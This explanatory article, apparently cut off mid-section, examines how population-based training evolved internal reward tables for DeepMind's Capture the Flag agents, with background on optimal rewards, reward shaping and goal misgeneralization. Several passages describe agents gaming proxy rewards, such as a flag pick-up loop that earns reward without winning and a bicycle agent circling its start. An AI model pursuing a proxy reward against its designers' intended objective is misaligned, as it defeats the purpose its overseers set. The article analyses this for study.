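# Learned internal reward functions in population-based training of game agents

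## Rewards, policies and populations of agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour so that it receives more reward. Usually a person writes the rule that computes the reward, and the rule stays fixed during training. In 2018 and 2019, the London laboratory DeepMind trained game-playing agents differently. Each agent that played Capture the Flag, a team game, had its own reward, which changed during training. In AlphaStar, a system for the strategy game StarCraft II, different agents trained toward different objectives. DeepMind wanted agents that win, but the numbers they learned from also measured things other than winning. This raises the question of whether an agent trained this way ends up with goals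 of its own. The answer depends partly on how the training works and partly on what "goal" means.

### Learning from reward

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepMind agents that play a flag game between two teams of two. Each team has a base with a flag in it. To score a capture, a player picks up the other team's flag by touching it, carries it home and touches the home flag, which has to be in its place. Tagging an opponent sends them back to base after a delay and makes them drop the flag if they are carrying it. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each player takes 4,500 actions per match, or fifteen a second.

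At every step, a red player receives an observation (a picture of what is in front of it) and chooses an action. The policy is the learned mapping from what the player has observed to the actions it takes. A first-person picture leaves out most of the map, so the policy has to use the history of observations, not just the latest one. In practice, the policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, and learning consists of changing the network's weights.

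Reward arrives step by step, so what learning tries to raise is a sum, the return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that scales reward down for each step of delay. Suppose only captures are rewarded, each capture earns a reward of 1, and the red player will make one capture twenty seconds from now, which is 300 steps. That capture adds about 0.05 to the present return if γ is 0.99, and about 0.74 if γ is 0.999. Two players with identical rewards but different discount factors therefore have slightly different training objectives.

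The value function predicts the return still to come. Suppose the red player is carrying blue's flag, is twenty seconds from home, and gets home six times in ten. Counting only that capture, and with γ at 0.999, the value of its situation is 0.6 × 0.74, or about 0.44, where 0.74 is the discount for the twenty-second delay. The player has this value even though it has earned no reward yet. Many learning algorithms use such predictions to judge actions. If the player turns into a side corridor and the predicted value rises from 0.44 to 0.60, the turn went better than expected, and the algorithm makes that turn more probable in similar situations. The predictions come from a consistency rule called the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a situation should equal the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the value of the situation that follows. Applying the rule repeatedly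 spreads the value of a capture back to earlier situations, first to the run home and then to the pick-up that began it.

Working back from a result to the actions that caused it is hard. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes this credit assignment problem as learning to associate actions with distant outcomes, and traces it to Marvin Minsky's work of 1961. Besides the delay, most actions make no difference to the result, and many different sequences of actions lead to the same one, so a lucky success is hard to tell from an earned one. In a team game, a teammate may also have caused the win, which the survey sets aside as a separate problem. Suppose the red player's only reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given at the end of the match. The player then has to judge 4,500 actions from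 a single number. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents on the match result alone, the agents learned nothing. Rewards this rare are still difficult to learn from, and *SpikeCredit* (2026), which proposes a new learning method for such cases, calls them a fundamental challenge.

The common remedy is reward shaping, which adds frequent rewards for intermediate events. The red player might earn half a point for picking up the flag and a little for each tag. A person or process has to decide how much each event is worth.

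### Self-play and Elo ratings

The red player also needs opponents. In self-play it meets copies of its own policy, so its opponents improve as fast as it does. Equally matched opponents are useful for learning, since a match whose result is certain teaches almost nothing. But self-play can be unstable, because the policy trains against its current behavior and may forget how to counter behavior it dropped earlier. Jaderberg and colleagues trained a population of different capture-the-flag agents in parallel and drew teammates and opponents from it, favoring players of similar skill.

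To match players by skill one has to measure it. The Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a number such that the difference between two numbers predicts the result:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

A lead of 200 points means A should win about 76% of the time, and a lead of 400 about 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so any one player's rating can be set to a convenient number. Chess has one player on each side, so for the flag game Jaderberg and colleagues assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings. If each red player is rated 100 points higher than each blue player, the red pair leads by 200 and should win about 76% of its matches. The assumption is convenient but a little crude. Two players who both rush forward may make a worse pair than the sum of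 their ratings implies, and a single number per player cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Still, the rating depends only on match results, not on how many flags a player touched during the matches.

### Population-based training

Learning also depends on hyperparameters, which are settings that the learning algorithm does not itself adjust. They include the discount factor and the learning rate, which governs how much each update changes the network. A common way to choose them is to run the whole training many times and keep the best run. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) proposed searching for them during a single round of training.

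In population-based training (PBT), many agents train at once, each with its own settings. Once an agent has trained long enough since its last change, it compares its score with those of other agents. If it is doing badly, it copies a better agent's network weights and settings, alters the copied settings at random, and resumes training. In the paper's reinforcement learning experiments, the populations had between 10 and 80 members, and an agent trained for one to ten million steps between comparisons. In one version, an agent in the bottom fifth copied an agent drawn at random from the top fifth. One way to alter the settings was to multiply each by 1.2 or 0.8.

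Compared with a random search using the same number of agents, PBT raised the best agent's average score from 93% to 106% of human performance on a set of three-dimensional tasks, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games. On six small StarCraft II tasks the gain was slight, from 36% to 39%. Two further tests on the three-dimensional tasks help to explain the gains. Copying only weights or only settings helped less than copying both. Agents that trained from the start with PBT's final settings did worse than agents whose settings changed during training, which suggests that the best settings change as an agent learns. PBT is greedy because agents copy whichever agents currently perform best, so a setting that would have helped later can be lost. Populations of ten or fewer also gave more erratic and sometimes poorer results.

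Jaderberg and colleagues also gave a toy example in which two workers had to bring two numbers, both starting at 0.9, down to zero. The workers could not train on the true score, which was 1.2 minus the sum of the two squares, so each trained on a stand-in. One stand-in counted only the first number, and the other counted only the second. Without copying, each worker corrected one number, ignored the other, and stalled at a true score of about 0.4. When the weaker worker copied the better one's solution every four steps and then slightly altered its own stand-in, the pair reached the best possible score. The true score was used only to decide which worker copied the other.

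Rewards can be tuned the same way. The amounts that the red player earns for pick-ups, tags and captures become settings, which agents copy from one another based on match results. In this two-tier optimisation, reinforcement learning trains the player on its reward, while a slower outer search adjusts that reward to increase the number of wins. The 2017 experiments already included a small instance of this, since one setting in the Atari runs was the weight on a reward that came from the agent's own network rather than the game.

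### Three things called a goal

Writers on these systems use "goal" in at least three ways. Pignatelli and colleagues use the ordinary textbook sense, in which the agent's goal is to learn a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues, in the Capture the Flag paper, use "high-level goal" to mean winning the match. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use "goal" to mean whatever the trained agent's behaviour appears to optimise. These three goals can differ for the same agent, so they need separate names.

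The **outer criterion** is the measure that determines which agents survive selection, or that people use to judge them. In the flag game, it is winning. The **internal reward** is a number computed from game events in a way specific to each agent, and reinforcement learning uses it to update that agent's policy. The **pursued goal** is what a trained policy steers toward, if anything, once it is no longer being updated.

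A red player might have an internal reward of 1 for making a capture, 0.5 for each flag pick-up and −1 whenever blue captures, with no discounting. In one match it picks up blue's flag six times, is tagged and loses it each time, and red loses 0–1. The player earns 3 − 1 = 2. In another match it picks up the flag once and brings it home, and red wins 1–0. The player earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. It earns more from the loss than from the win, although the win is better by the outer criterion. The half point for a pick-up is in effect a guess about how matches are won, and in this case it is misleading. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix ends with means in this way. A second red player might earn most of its internal reward from tags but be judged by the same outer criterion.

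After training stops and the network is frozen, the player still acts, though no reward needs to be computed. If blue's flag always stood on a stand at the back of the base during training, a player that heads for the flag and a player that heads for the stand would have earned exactly the same reward. If the flag is then moved to the courtyard, the first player goes to the courtyard and the second runs to the empty stand. The two players pursue different goals even though their internal rewards were identical. The second player's goal also differs from winning, so in its case the internal reward, the pursued goal and winning are all different.

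Langosco and colleagues observed this in agents trained in mazes that held keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped the agents earn more reward. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which delayed their reward without increasing it. The keys are much like pick-ups in the flag game, except that the keys never earned reward, whereas a designer or a search may well attach reward to pick-ups.

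The goal an agent pursues can also be closer to winning than its internal reward is. PBT copies network weights as well as settings, so match results shape the policy directly as well as through the reward. Suppose one red player happens to hang back and guard its own flag when red leads with a minute to go. It gives up some pick-ups and earns less internal reward than it could, but wins more matches. PBT then copies its weights to other agents, which acquire the same habit. Further reinforcement learning will tend to remove the habit, because the internal reward does not favor it. How much of the habit lasts depends on how fast PBT and reinforcement learning run.

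*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that an agent trained to maximise reward need not want reward. The essay addresses policy-gradient learning, in which reward makes certain actions more probable in certain situations. This process does not require the finished policy to represent reward or seek it. Someone who prefers the textbook sense can reply that a strong agent behaves much as a reward-maximiser would in its training conditions, and that calling reward its goal often predicts its behaviour well. But behaviour under familiar conditions cannot settle the dispute, because an agent that seeks the flag and one that seeks the flag's stand behave alike until somebody moves the flag. Turner also argues that selection favours whatever goes along with the measure it uses as strongly as it favours pursuit of the measure itself.

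DeepMind's agents therefore raise two questions. The first is whether a reward that evolved during training is an objective the agent holds or only a tool that shaped it. The second is what such cases show about how selection determines agents' goals when agents are selected only for winning.

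## Why a reward other than winning can produce more wins

In Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues' agents at DeepMind learned nothing from a reward for winning. Earlier work gives a general explanation. A learner has limited time, limited senses and an imperfect learning algorithm, so the reward that brings it the most wins can be a reward for something else. This explanation is broader than the rarity of match results, which one might expect more training to overcome.

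### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, keep two quantities apart. Fitness, written F, is an outer criterion that scores an agent's whole life. The reward, written r, is the agent's internal reward. The researcher fixes the agent's learning algorithm, a set R of candidate rewards and a range of environments. Each candidate then gets a trial. An untrained agent starts in an environment drawn at random, learns from that reward until its life ends, and leaves a history h of everything it observed and did. The optimal reward r* is the candidate whose histories have the highest average fitness:

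r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)]

E averages over the environments and over chance events within a life. Because F covers the whole life, mistakes made while learning count against a reward, even if the agent ends up with an excellent policy. The best reward also depends on the agent, and may change with a longer life, better senses or a different learning algorithm.

The set of rewards R always includes a fitness-based reward, one whose total over a lifetime equals the fitness. The optimal reward in R therefore cannot do worse than the fitness-based one, but this is true by definition and not very informative. Experiments are needed to find out how much better it does and what it rewards.

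### Thirst, boxes and worms

Singh, Lewis and Barto first placed an agent in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. These locations stayed fixed during each life but varied between lives. Fitness rose by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry, and eating prevented hunger for only one step. Drinking did not itself raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. The researchers tested 3,240 rewards, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lives of 75,000 steps. They scored each reward using the learning rate and amount of random exploration that worked best for it, so that poor settings would not put any reward at a disadvantage.

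Many rewards beat the best fitness-based one, and all of them penalised thirst. In the best reward, the penalty was 0.01 for a step spent hungry and 0.05 for a step spent hungry and thirsty. Performance peaked at this extra thirst penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties around it helped. Rewards that made quenching thirst too attractive kept the agent from getting thirsty, but it ate less. As Singh and colleagues put it, a good reward turns a distant pressure on fitness into an immediate pressure on behaviour. The agent does not have to learn, through a long chain of predictions, that drinking now makes eating possible later.

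A second experiment had two boxes in place of the food and water. When the agent opened a closed box, the food inside escaped unless the agent ate it on the next step, while the box was half-open. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that half could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 rewards still favoured opening boxes, because it gave a penalty of 0.01 for a hungry step if a box was half-open and 0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them, and when food arrived they immediately ate at close to their full rate. Agents with the fitness-based reward could only then start learning that boxes contain food. Here too, some rewards encouraged the proxy too strongly, so agents kept both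 boxes open even more of the time and had too little time left to eat.

The gap was far larger in the sequel, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues. An agent acted for 10,000 steps in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sat at the end of one corridor, invisible until the agent reached it, and whenever the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. Fitness was the number of worms eaten. The agent built a statistical model of its world and, at every step, computed the best plan under that model. But it wrongly treated its current observation as a full description of the world, when where the worm could be depended on which corridors the agent had already checked.

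The candidate rewards combined a payment for eating with a payment for novelty. The novelty payment was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. Averaged over 200 environments, the results were:

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
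| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did much worse than one that moved at random. Its model kept predicting worms where it had met them before, and it got stuck acting on those predictions. The novelty reward drove the agent to check the other corridors, although it did not correct the model. An agent with the best reward function ate about once every 24 steps but received a novelty reward on nearly every step, so almost all of its internal reward came from novelty rather than fitness. The reward function still had to give eating some weight, because otherwise an agent beside a worm would rarely have eaten it.

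Singh and colleagues say this advantage would disappear if the agent had a stable world, an adequate description of its state, a learning algorithm that converges and enough time. An agent with a simple fitness-based reward would then reach the policy with the highest fitness. They quote a similar argument from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world does best by valuing only its number of descendants, while an agent without that understanding benefits from valuing eating and sex as well. The proxy rewards in the experiments make up for something the agent lacks, such as time in the boxes experiment and memory in the worms experiment.

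### Evaluations that evolution supplied

Singh and colleagues found their rewards by trying large numbers of candidates. David Ackley and Michael Littman had earlier used simulated evolution for this search, in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991). As Mitchell and Forrest describe it in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (1993), the agents lived on a grid with food, predators and hiding places, and each had two neural networks. An evaluation network rated how good the agent's situation was, and its weights were inherited and stayed fixed for life. An action network chose the agent's moves, and its weights were also inherited, but learning changed them. After each move, the agent compared its new evaluation with the previous one and used the comparison as its reinforcement signal.

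Agents that gathered enough energy reproduced, with mutations, and agents that starved or met a predator died, so selection happened without an explicit fitness function. An agent born with an evaluation network that rated being near food highly would learn to approach food, and its descendants would inherit the rating. This is two-tier optimisation, with survival and reproduction as the outer criterion.

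In the original work, populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest before dying out. Those that only learned came close behind, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. The work left out many of its settings and gave no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* and ran 4,000 trials of each kind, capped at 2,000 steps. Their neural-network populations lasted 1,075 steps on average with evolution and learning, 1,015 with learning alone and 837 with evolution alone. Agents that walked at random lasted 864. The order of the three main conditions matches the original. But adding evolution to learning extended survival by only about 60 steps, which is modest support for the idea that evolved evaluations matter a great deal, though the 2,000-step cap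 gave evolution rather little time to work.

Mitchell and Forrest report that early in a run, the genes that made nearness to food rewarding hardly varied across the population, while the genes for the agents' initial actions varied more. Later the pattern reversed. By then agents were born approaching food, so they no longer needed a reward to teach them to do it, and mutations in the reward genes did less harm. Selection had preserved the reward only while learning depended on it. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed this effect or measured its strength.

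### Shaping rewards and the flag loop

An extra reward that seems helpful can also teach an agent the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an example from Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

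Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe in this respect. Give every state s of the game a number Φ(s), its potential, and whenever the agent moves from s to a next state s′, add to its reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Whatever potentials the designer chooses, the policies that were best before the addition are still best after it. Over two steps, the additions to the return are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and γ × (γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, leaving γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀). The same cancellation happens at every later step, so for a whole match of T steps the additions come to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero once the match is over, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it is the same whatever the agent does afterwards. Every policy loses the same amount, and their ranking stays as it was.

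Ng and colleagues also proved that an extra reward that lacks this form can make a worse policy score best, unless more is known about the environment. Their proof concerns a single agent. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) extended the guarantee to games with several players, where potential-based additions preserve the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

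Rewards for game events generally lack the required form, because they add reward when a player enters a situation and subtract none when it leaves. Suppose a red player receives 1 for each capture and 0.5 for each time it picks up blue's flag, with no discounting, in a five-minute match. If it plays carefully and brings the flag home once a minute, it makes five captures, receives 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 and, if blue never scores, wins 5–0. Suppose it instead rushes in, touches the flag, gets tagged and reappears at its base, repeating this every fifteen seconds while blue puts the flag back. It then makes twenty pick-ups and no captures, so it receives 20 × 0.5 = 10 but can at best draw 0–0.

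Now let the potential be 0.5 while the player carries the flag and 0 otherwise. The player still gains half a point when it picks up the flag, but it loses that half point when it stops carrying the flag, whether it was tagged or made the capture. The capture still earns 1 point.

| Payment for a pick-up | Twenty pick-ups, no captures | Five captures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, never taken back | 10 | 7.5 |
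| 0.25, never taken back | 5 | 6.25 |
| 0.5, taken back when the player stops carrying | 0 | 5 |

With the potential, the player gains no reward from the loop, however often they repeat it. The middle row shows that a fixed reward does not always mislead the player, but there is no guarantee that it won't. Whether it does depends on its size and on how long each activity takes.

The fixed reward for pick-ups can't be expressed as a change in potential, even if the state includes the number of past pick-ups and the potential is set to half that number. Each pick-up would then raise the potential by 0.5, matching the fixed reward. But the potential has to be zero once the match is over, so the player would lose all its half points at the end, whereas it keeps them under the fixed reward.

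Designers still often do without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler, direct rewards that can change which policy is best. This may be partly because the guarantee concerns the best policy, which a real learner may never reach. Singh and colleagues make this their main objection to potential-based shaping as a general remedy. For example, the worm-eating agent computed the best plan under its mistaken model at every step. The theorem of Ng and colleagues also applies inside that model, so no choice of potentials would have changed the plan. The novelty reward helped because it changed which behaviour was best.

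Shaping can speed up learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. This explains why, among the fitness-based rewards in the box experiment, those with a small penalty for every hungry step did much better than those that set hungry steps at zero. With γ at 0.99, a potential of 1 everywhere amounts to a penalty of 0.01 per step, which by Wiewiora's result is the same as starting the agent with every action overrated by 1. Such an agent explores, because it lowers its estimate of each action it tries and then moves on to another. The effect wears off as the estimates become accurate, whereas a thirst penalty or a novelty bonus lasts for the agent's whole life.

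### How the gap should depend on the learner

The theory predicts that the more a learner is limited, the more its best reward should pay for things other than fitness, and that the gap should shrink as the limits ease. The red player's pick-up payment shows how this could play out during training. Let a capture take c seconds, a round of the loop take l seconds, and a pick-up pay p. The loop earns p/l per second and captures earn (1 + p)/c, so the loop pays better when

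p > l / (c − l)

The same bonus can help a beginner, mislead an intermediate player and do little harm to a good one. A beginner that never gets the flag home earns nothing from captures, so a bonus of half a point may be the only thing that teaches it to go near the flag. For a player that takes 60 seconds to capture and 15 to complete a round of the loop, any bonus above a third of a point makes the loop earn more than capturing. If the player improves until a capture takes 30 seconds, the threshold rises to a full point, and half a point is too small to make the loop better.

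This is a reason to let rewards change while the agent learns. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) tests one way to do this, in which simulated creatures revise their own reward functions during their lives. Without outside intervention, the population gave up a behaviour that its rewards had at first encouraged but that turned out to be harmful.

Some of an agent's limits remain however long it trains. A player in the flag game, for example, sees only what is in front of it. Discounting is another such limit, because it applies to the agent's return but not to its fitness. With γ at 0.999, a win worth 1 at the end of a 4,500-step match adds only about 0.01 to the return at the opening step, although it counts in full toward fitness. There is therefore no reason to expect the best reward for such an agent to converge on a reward for winning alone, even after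 long training.

The evidence for the predicted relation is weaker than the argument for it. Singh and colleagues' experiments differ from one another in many ways, and none varies a single limit, such as memory, while holding the rest of the agent constant. Their optimal reward problem also evaluates rewards differently from PBT. It uses each candidate reward to train a new agent for a whole lifetime, whereas PBT scores a reward by how well an agent already trained on earlier rewards plays over the next stretch. PBT can therefore adjust rewards as the players improve, but a reward can also score well because of skills the agent had before the reward was in place.

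## How the Capture the Flag agents' rewards were evolved

Jaderberg and colleagues named their Capture the Flag agents "For The Win", or FTW. Each agent learned from internal rewards for thirteen kinds of game event, none of which was winning the match. Population-based training adjusted the size of those rewards according to match results. The designers chose the thirteen events and decided in advance whether each was good or bad.

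### The rules of the game

Capture the Flag is a mode of Quake III Arena, a first-person video game from 1999. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flags home, and a capture counts only while the scoring team's own flag is at its base. If each team is holding the other's flag, neither can score until someone tags a carrier.

A tagged carrier drops the flag. A player from the carrier's team who touches the dropped flag picks it up and can continue the run. If a player from the team that owns the flag touches it first, the flag goes straight back to its base.

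Every match takes place on a randomly chosen map, either an indoor maze or open, hilly country, so an agent can't rely on knowing one layout. Each agent controls one player and can't communicate privately with its teammate. It receives an 84 by 84 pixel image that includes its team, shield and flag status. At each step it chooses one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging.

### Two objectives

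Agent p has a policy π_p and a table w_p that says how much each event is worth to it. Its reinforcement learning tries to raise the inner objective:

J_inner(π_p | w_p) = E[ Σ γᵗ w_p(ρ_{p,t}) ], summed from t = 0 to t = T

Here t counts the steps of a match and T is the last step. The game emits the signal ρ_{p,t} at step t if something that counts for agent p, such as a pick-up, has happened. The table turns this signal into a reward, and γᵗ scales the reward down for its delay. E averages over whatever varies between matches, including the other three players, the map, and the actions the four policies happen to choose. The bar means "given", so the table stays fixed while learning changes the policy.

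The outer objective is the one that PBT tries to raise:

J_outer(w_p, φ_p | **π**) = E[ probability that agent p's team wins ]

The symbol φ_p stands for the agent's hyperparameters, such as its learning rate, and the bold **π** stands for the policies of the whole population. The table and the hyperparameters now vary, and agent p plays with the policy it learns by training on J_inner with them. A draw counts as half a win because the formula breaks ties at random.

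J_outer depends only on the match result, with no discounting, so a win by one capture in the last second counts as much as a win by ten captures. J_inner adds up discounted rewards for game events and does not include the match result. The two objectives are connected only because some reward tables produce policies that win more often than others.

### Thirteen events and their signs

The table holds one number for each of thirteen events. Jaderberg and colleagues fixed the sign of each number by hand. The last column below gives Quake III Arena's default points, which they used as a hand-made reward for comparison agents.

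| Event | Sign | Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent tags me while I carry the flag | − | 0 |
| An opponent tags me while I have no flag | − | 0 |
| I capture the flag | + | 6 |
| I pick up the flag | + | 1 |
| I return my team's flag | + | 1 |
| My teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| My teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| My teammate returns our flag | + | 0 |
| I tag an opponent who carries the flag | + | 2 |
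| I tag an opponent who has no flag | + | 1 |
| The opponents capture our flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents pick up our flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents return their flag | − | 0 |

The Quake points cover only six of the events and include no penalties, so a player loses no points when an opponent tags it or scores. The evolved tables assign a value to all thirteen events, including five whose values are always negative. The agent's network receives the screen and the previous step's reward as inputs, but not the list of events.

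In *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) write that the learned reward lets agents "generate their own internal goals, such as capturing a flag". This gives the agents too much credit. Capturing a flag was on the list of rewarded events from the start, with a positive sign, and training could change only its weight relative to the other twelve events. The announcement also describes match results as the agents' only reinforcement signal and says that nobody told them the rules. Both statements fit the outer search better than the inner one, because every reward the agents received reflected the judgment of someone who knew the rules and had decided that returning a flag is good and getting tagged is bad. Stooke, Dalibard and colleagues (2020), in *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a later DeepMind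 paper that reused the FTW training method, write more modestly that PBT evolved weightings for several possible reward events, so that agents received reward more often than captures or match results would provide it.

The penalty for getting tagged with the flag can offset the reward for picking it up when a player repeatedly picks up the flag and loses it. If a pick-up adds 0.5 to the reward and getting tagged with the flag subtracts 0.5, the loop yields no net reward without discounting, much as it would under the safe form of shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell worked out. However, with γ at 0.99 and a potential of 0.5 for carrying the flag, the safe form would also subtract 0.005 from the carrier's reward at every step, and the table has no entry for holding a flag. Nothing in the search pushes the two weights to be equal in size either, except that agents with lopsided weights may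 win less.

### Starting weights

Each agent's initial weights came from a simple formula:

starting weight = sign × ε, with ε drawn log-uniformly from 0.1 to 10

A log-uniform draw is equally likely to land in any two ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, so half of the draws fall between 0.1 and 1 and half between 1 and 10. An agent that draws 0.3 for its pick-up weight starts with a reward of +0.3 for picking up the flag.

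The 2018 text doesn't make clear whether an agent draws ε once or separately for each event. The formula gives ε no event index, and according to the text the sampling was independent for each agent. Both suggest one draw per agent. An agent that drew 0.3 would then start with +0.3 for all eight good events and −0.3 for all five bad ones, so a capture would earn it the same reward as tagging an opponent. All thirty agents would start with rewards in the same proportions, differing only in scale.

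Doubling every reward doubles every policy's return, so scale alone does not change which policy earns the most reward. Scale does affect learning somewhat, because the training update also contains terms that don't depend on the reward table, including one that encourages varied actions, and larger rewards make these terms count for less. Tuning the overall scale is therefore partly another way of tuning hyperparameters.

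With a separate draw for each event, the thirty initial agents would be far more varied. One might value a pick-up at 8 and a capture at 0.2, and another the reverse, so selection could act on these differences early on. With a single draw, nearly every difference in the ratios between rewards would have to come from later mutations, which were small and infrequent.

### From a match to an update

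Training ran 1,920 matches at a time. For each match, the system picked a map and one agent at random, then drew three more agents from the population, favouring those of similar strength. An agent with an even chance against the first got the highest weight, and one that the first would beat five times in six got about 14% of that weight. The system then split the four agents into two teams at random, so an agent's teammate in one match could be its opponent in the next, and teammates could have quite different reward tables.

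During the match, each agent's table converted events into rewards. After every 100 steps, the match sent each player's observations, actions and rewards to the part of the system that trained that agent. That part updated the agent's network once for every 32 of these stretches, or 3,200 steps of play. The policy had often changed a little between the match and the update, and the learning algorithm corrected for this. Each update also trained the network on two side tasks, predicting rewards and learning to control changes in the image, which help it form useful representations.

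Each match's result changed the players' Elo ratings but was not part of the reward. Each agent played about 450,000 matches, or two billion steps.

### Copying and mutation

From time to time, PBT took an agent, picked another from the population of 30, and used their ratings to estimate how often a team of two copies of the first would beat a team of two copies of the second. No such match occurred in training, because no match included the same agent twice. The estimate therefore depends entirely on adding up individual ratings, and it would be too high for an agent that gets in the way of its own copy.

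If the first agent did badly enough, it copied the other's network, reward table and hyperparameters. The threshold for copying is the other unclear point in the 2018 text, which says that if an agent's estimated chance of winning was below 70%, "the losing agent" copied "the better agent". Taken literally, this would make an agent with a 60% chance copy a weaker opponent, which does not fit the word "better". The intended rule may have been that any agent with less than an even chance copied its opponent. Or the better agent may have needed at least a 70% chance, so that the loser copied only if its own chance was 30% or less. This second rule requires a rating gap of about 74 points per player.

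The difference affects how strict selection was. If trailing by a single point is enough, about half of all comparisons lead to copying, and many of the outcomes depend on random errors in the ratings. Requiring a 74-point gap would let slightly weaker agents survive with their different reward tables.

Suppose one agent has a rating of 1,400 and values a pick-up at 2.0, while another has a rating of 1,520 and values it at 0.50. Two copies of the first trail two copies of the second by 240 points and should win about 20% of the time. Under any of these readings, the first agent therefore replaces its network and its weight of 2.0 with the second agent's network and weight of 0.50. The inherited weight then has a 5% chance of changing by 20%. If increases and decreases are equally likely, it has a 2.5% chance each of becoming 0.60 or 0.40, and otherwise stays at 0.50.

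After this step the agent could not copy or mutate again for 1,000 matches, a burn-in period in which its policy could adapt to the new settings. If an agent with the weight of 0.60 then does well, others copy it, and some of the copies may mutate upwards again:

0.50 → 0.60 → 0.72 → 0.86 → 1.04

Four 20% increases roughly double a weight (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), and three 20% decreases roughly halve it (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). An increase followed by a decrease leaves the weight 4% lower (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96), so a weight that did not affect selection would tend to shrink slowly.

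Mutations like these were rare. If each of the thirteen weights has its own 5% chance of changing, about half of all copies inherit the table unchanged. The burn-in period allows each of the 30 places in the population at most about 450 rounds of copying during training. Any one weight would therefore mutate upward less than once per thousand matches across the population. From equal starting weights, it would take about eight mutations in one line of descent to make a capture six times as valuable as a pick-up, as it is in the Quake points. That is possible within the available rounds, but it leaves little room to fine-tune thirteen weights at once.

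Selection also could not isolate the effect of a single weight. A rating reflects an agent's network, hyperparameters and reward table together, and a 20% change to one weight probably has a small effect compared with the rest. A weight can spread because it belongs to an agent with a good network, much as a neutral gene can spread when it is close to a useful one. Stooke and colleagues kept the FTW method, including the evolved event weights, and changed only the structure of the agent's memory and some associated training terms. Against scripted opponents of a fixed skill level, the win rate rose from 50% with a plain memory to nearly 90% with the best version. A rising win rate in a population therefore does not by itself show that its reward tables have improved.

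### What the search could not reach

Mutation multiplied a weight by 1.2 or 0.8, so a weight could never change sign or reach zero. An agent therefore could not evolve a reward for letting an opponent tag it, even if the trip back to base were sometimes a useful shortcut for defending. It also could not evolve a dislike of its teammate's captures, though it could become nearly indifferent to them, since about ten downward mutations reduce a weight to a tenth of its value.

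The search could not add events to the list. The list did not include staying near one's own flag, keeping close to a teammate or leading the match, so agents could not receive direct rewards for these. An agent might still learn to stay near its flag, but only because doing so led to tags and returns or prevented captures.

Each reward in the table was also a single number that did not depend on the game situation. The table therefore cannot match the outer criterion, because how much a capture helps a team win depends on the score. Suppose ten seconds remain and a red player can attack or guard. If it attacks, red scores once with probability 0.5, blue scores once with probability 0.4, and otherwise nobody scores. If it guards, nobody scores. Let the player's reward be a for a red capture and −b for a blue capture, and suppose either capture would come after the same delay. Before discounting,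 the expected reward is then 0.5a − 0.4b for attacking and zero for guarding.

| Score before the choice | Expected result if red attacks | Expected result if red guards |
|---|---|---|
| Red leads 1–0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Red trails 0–1 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

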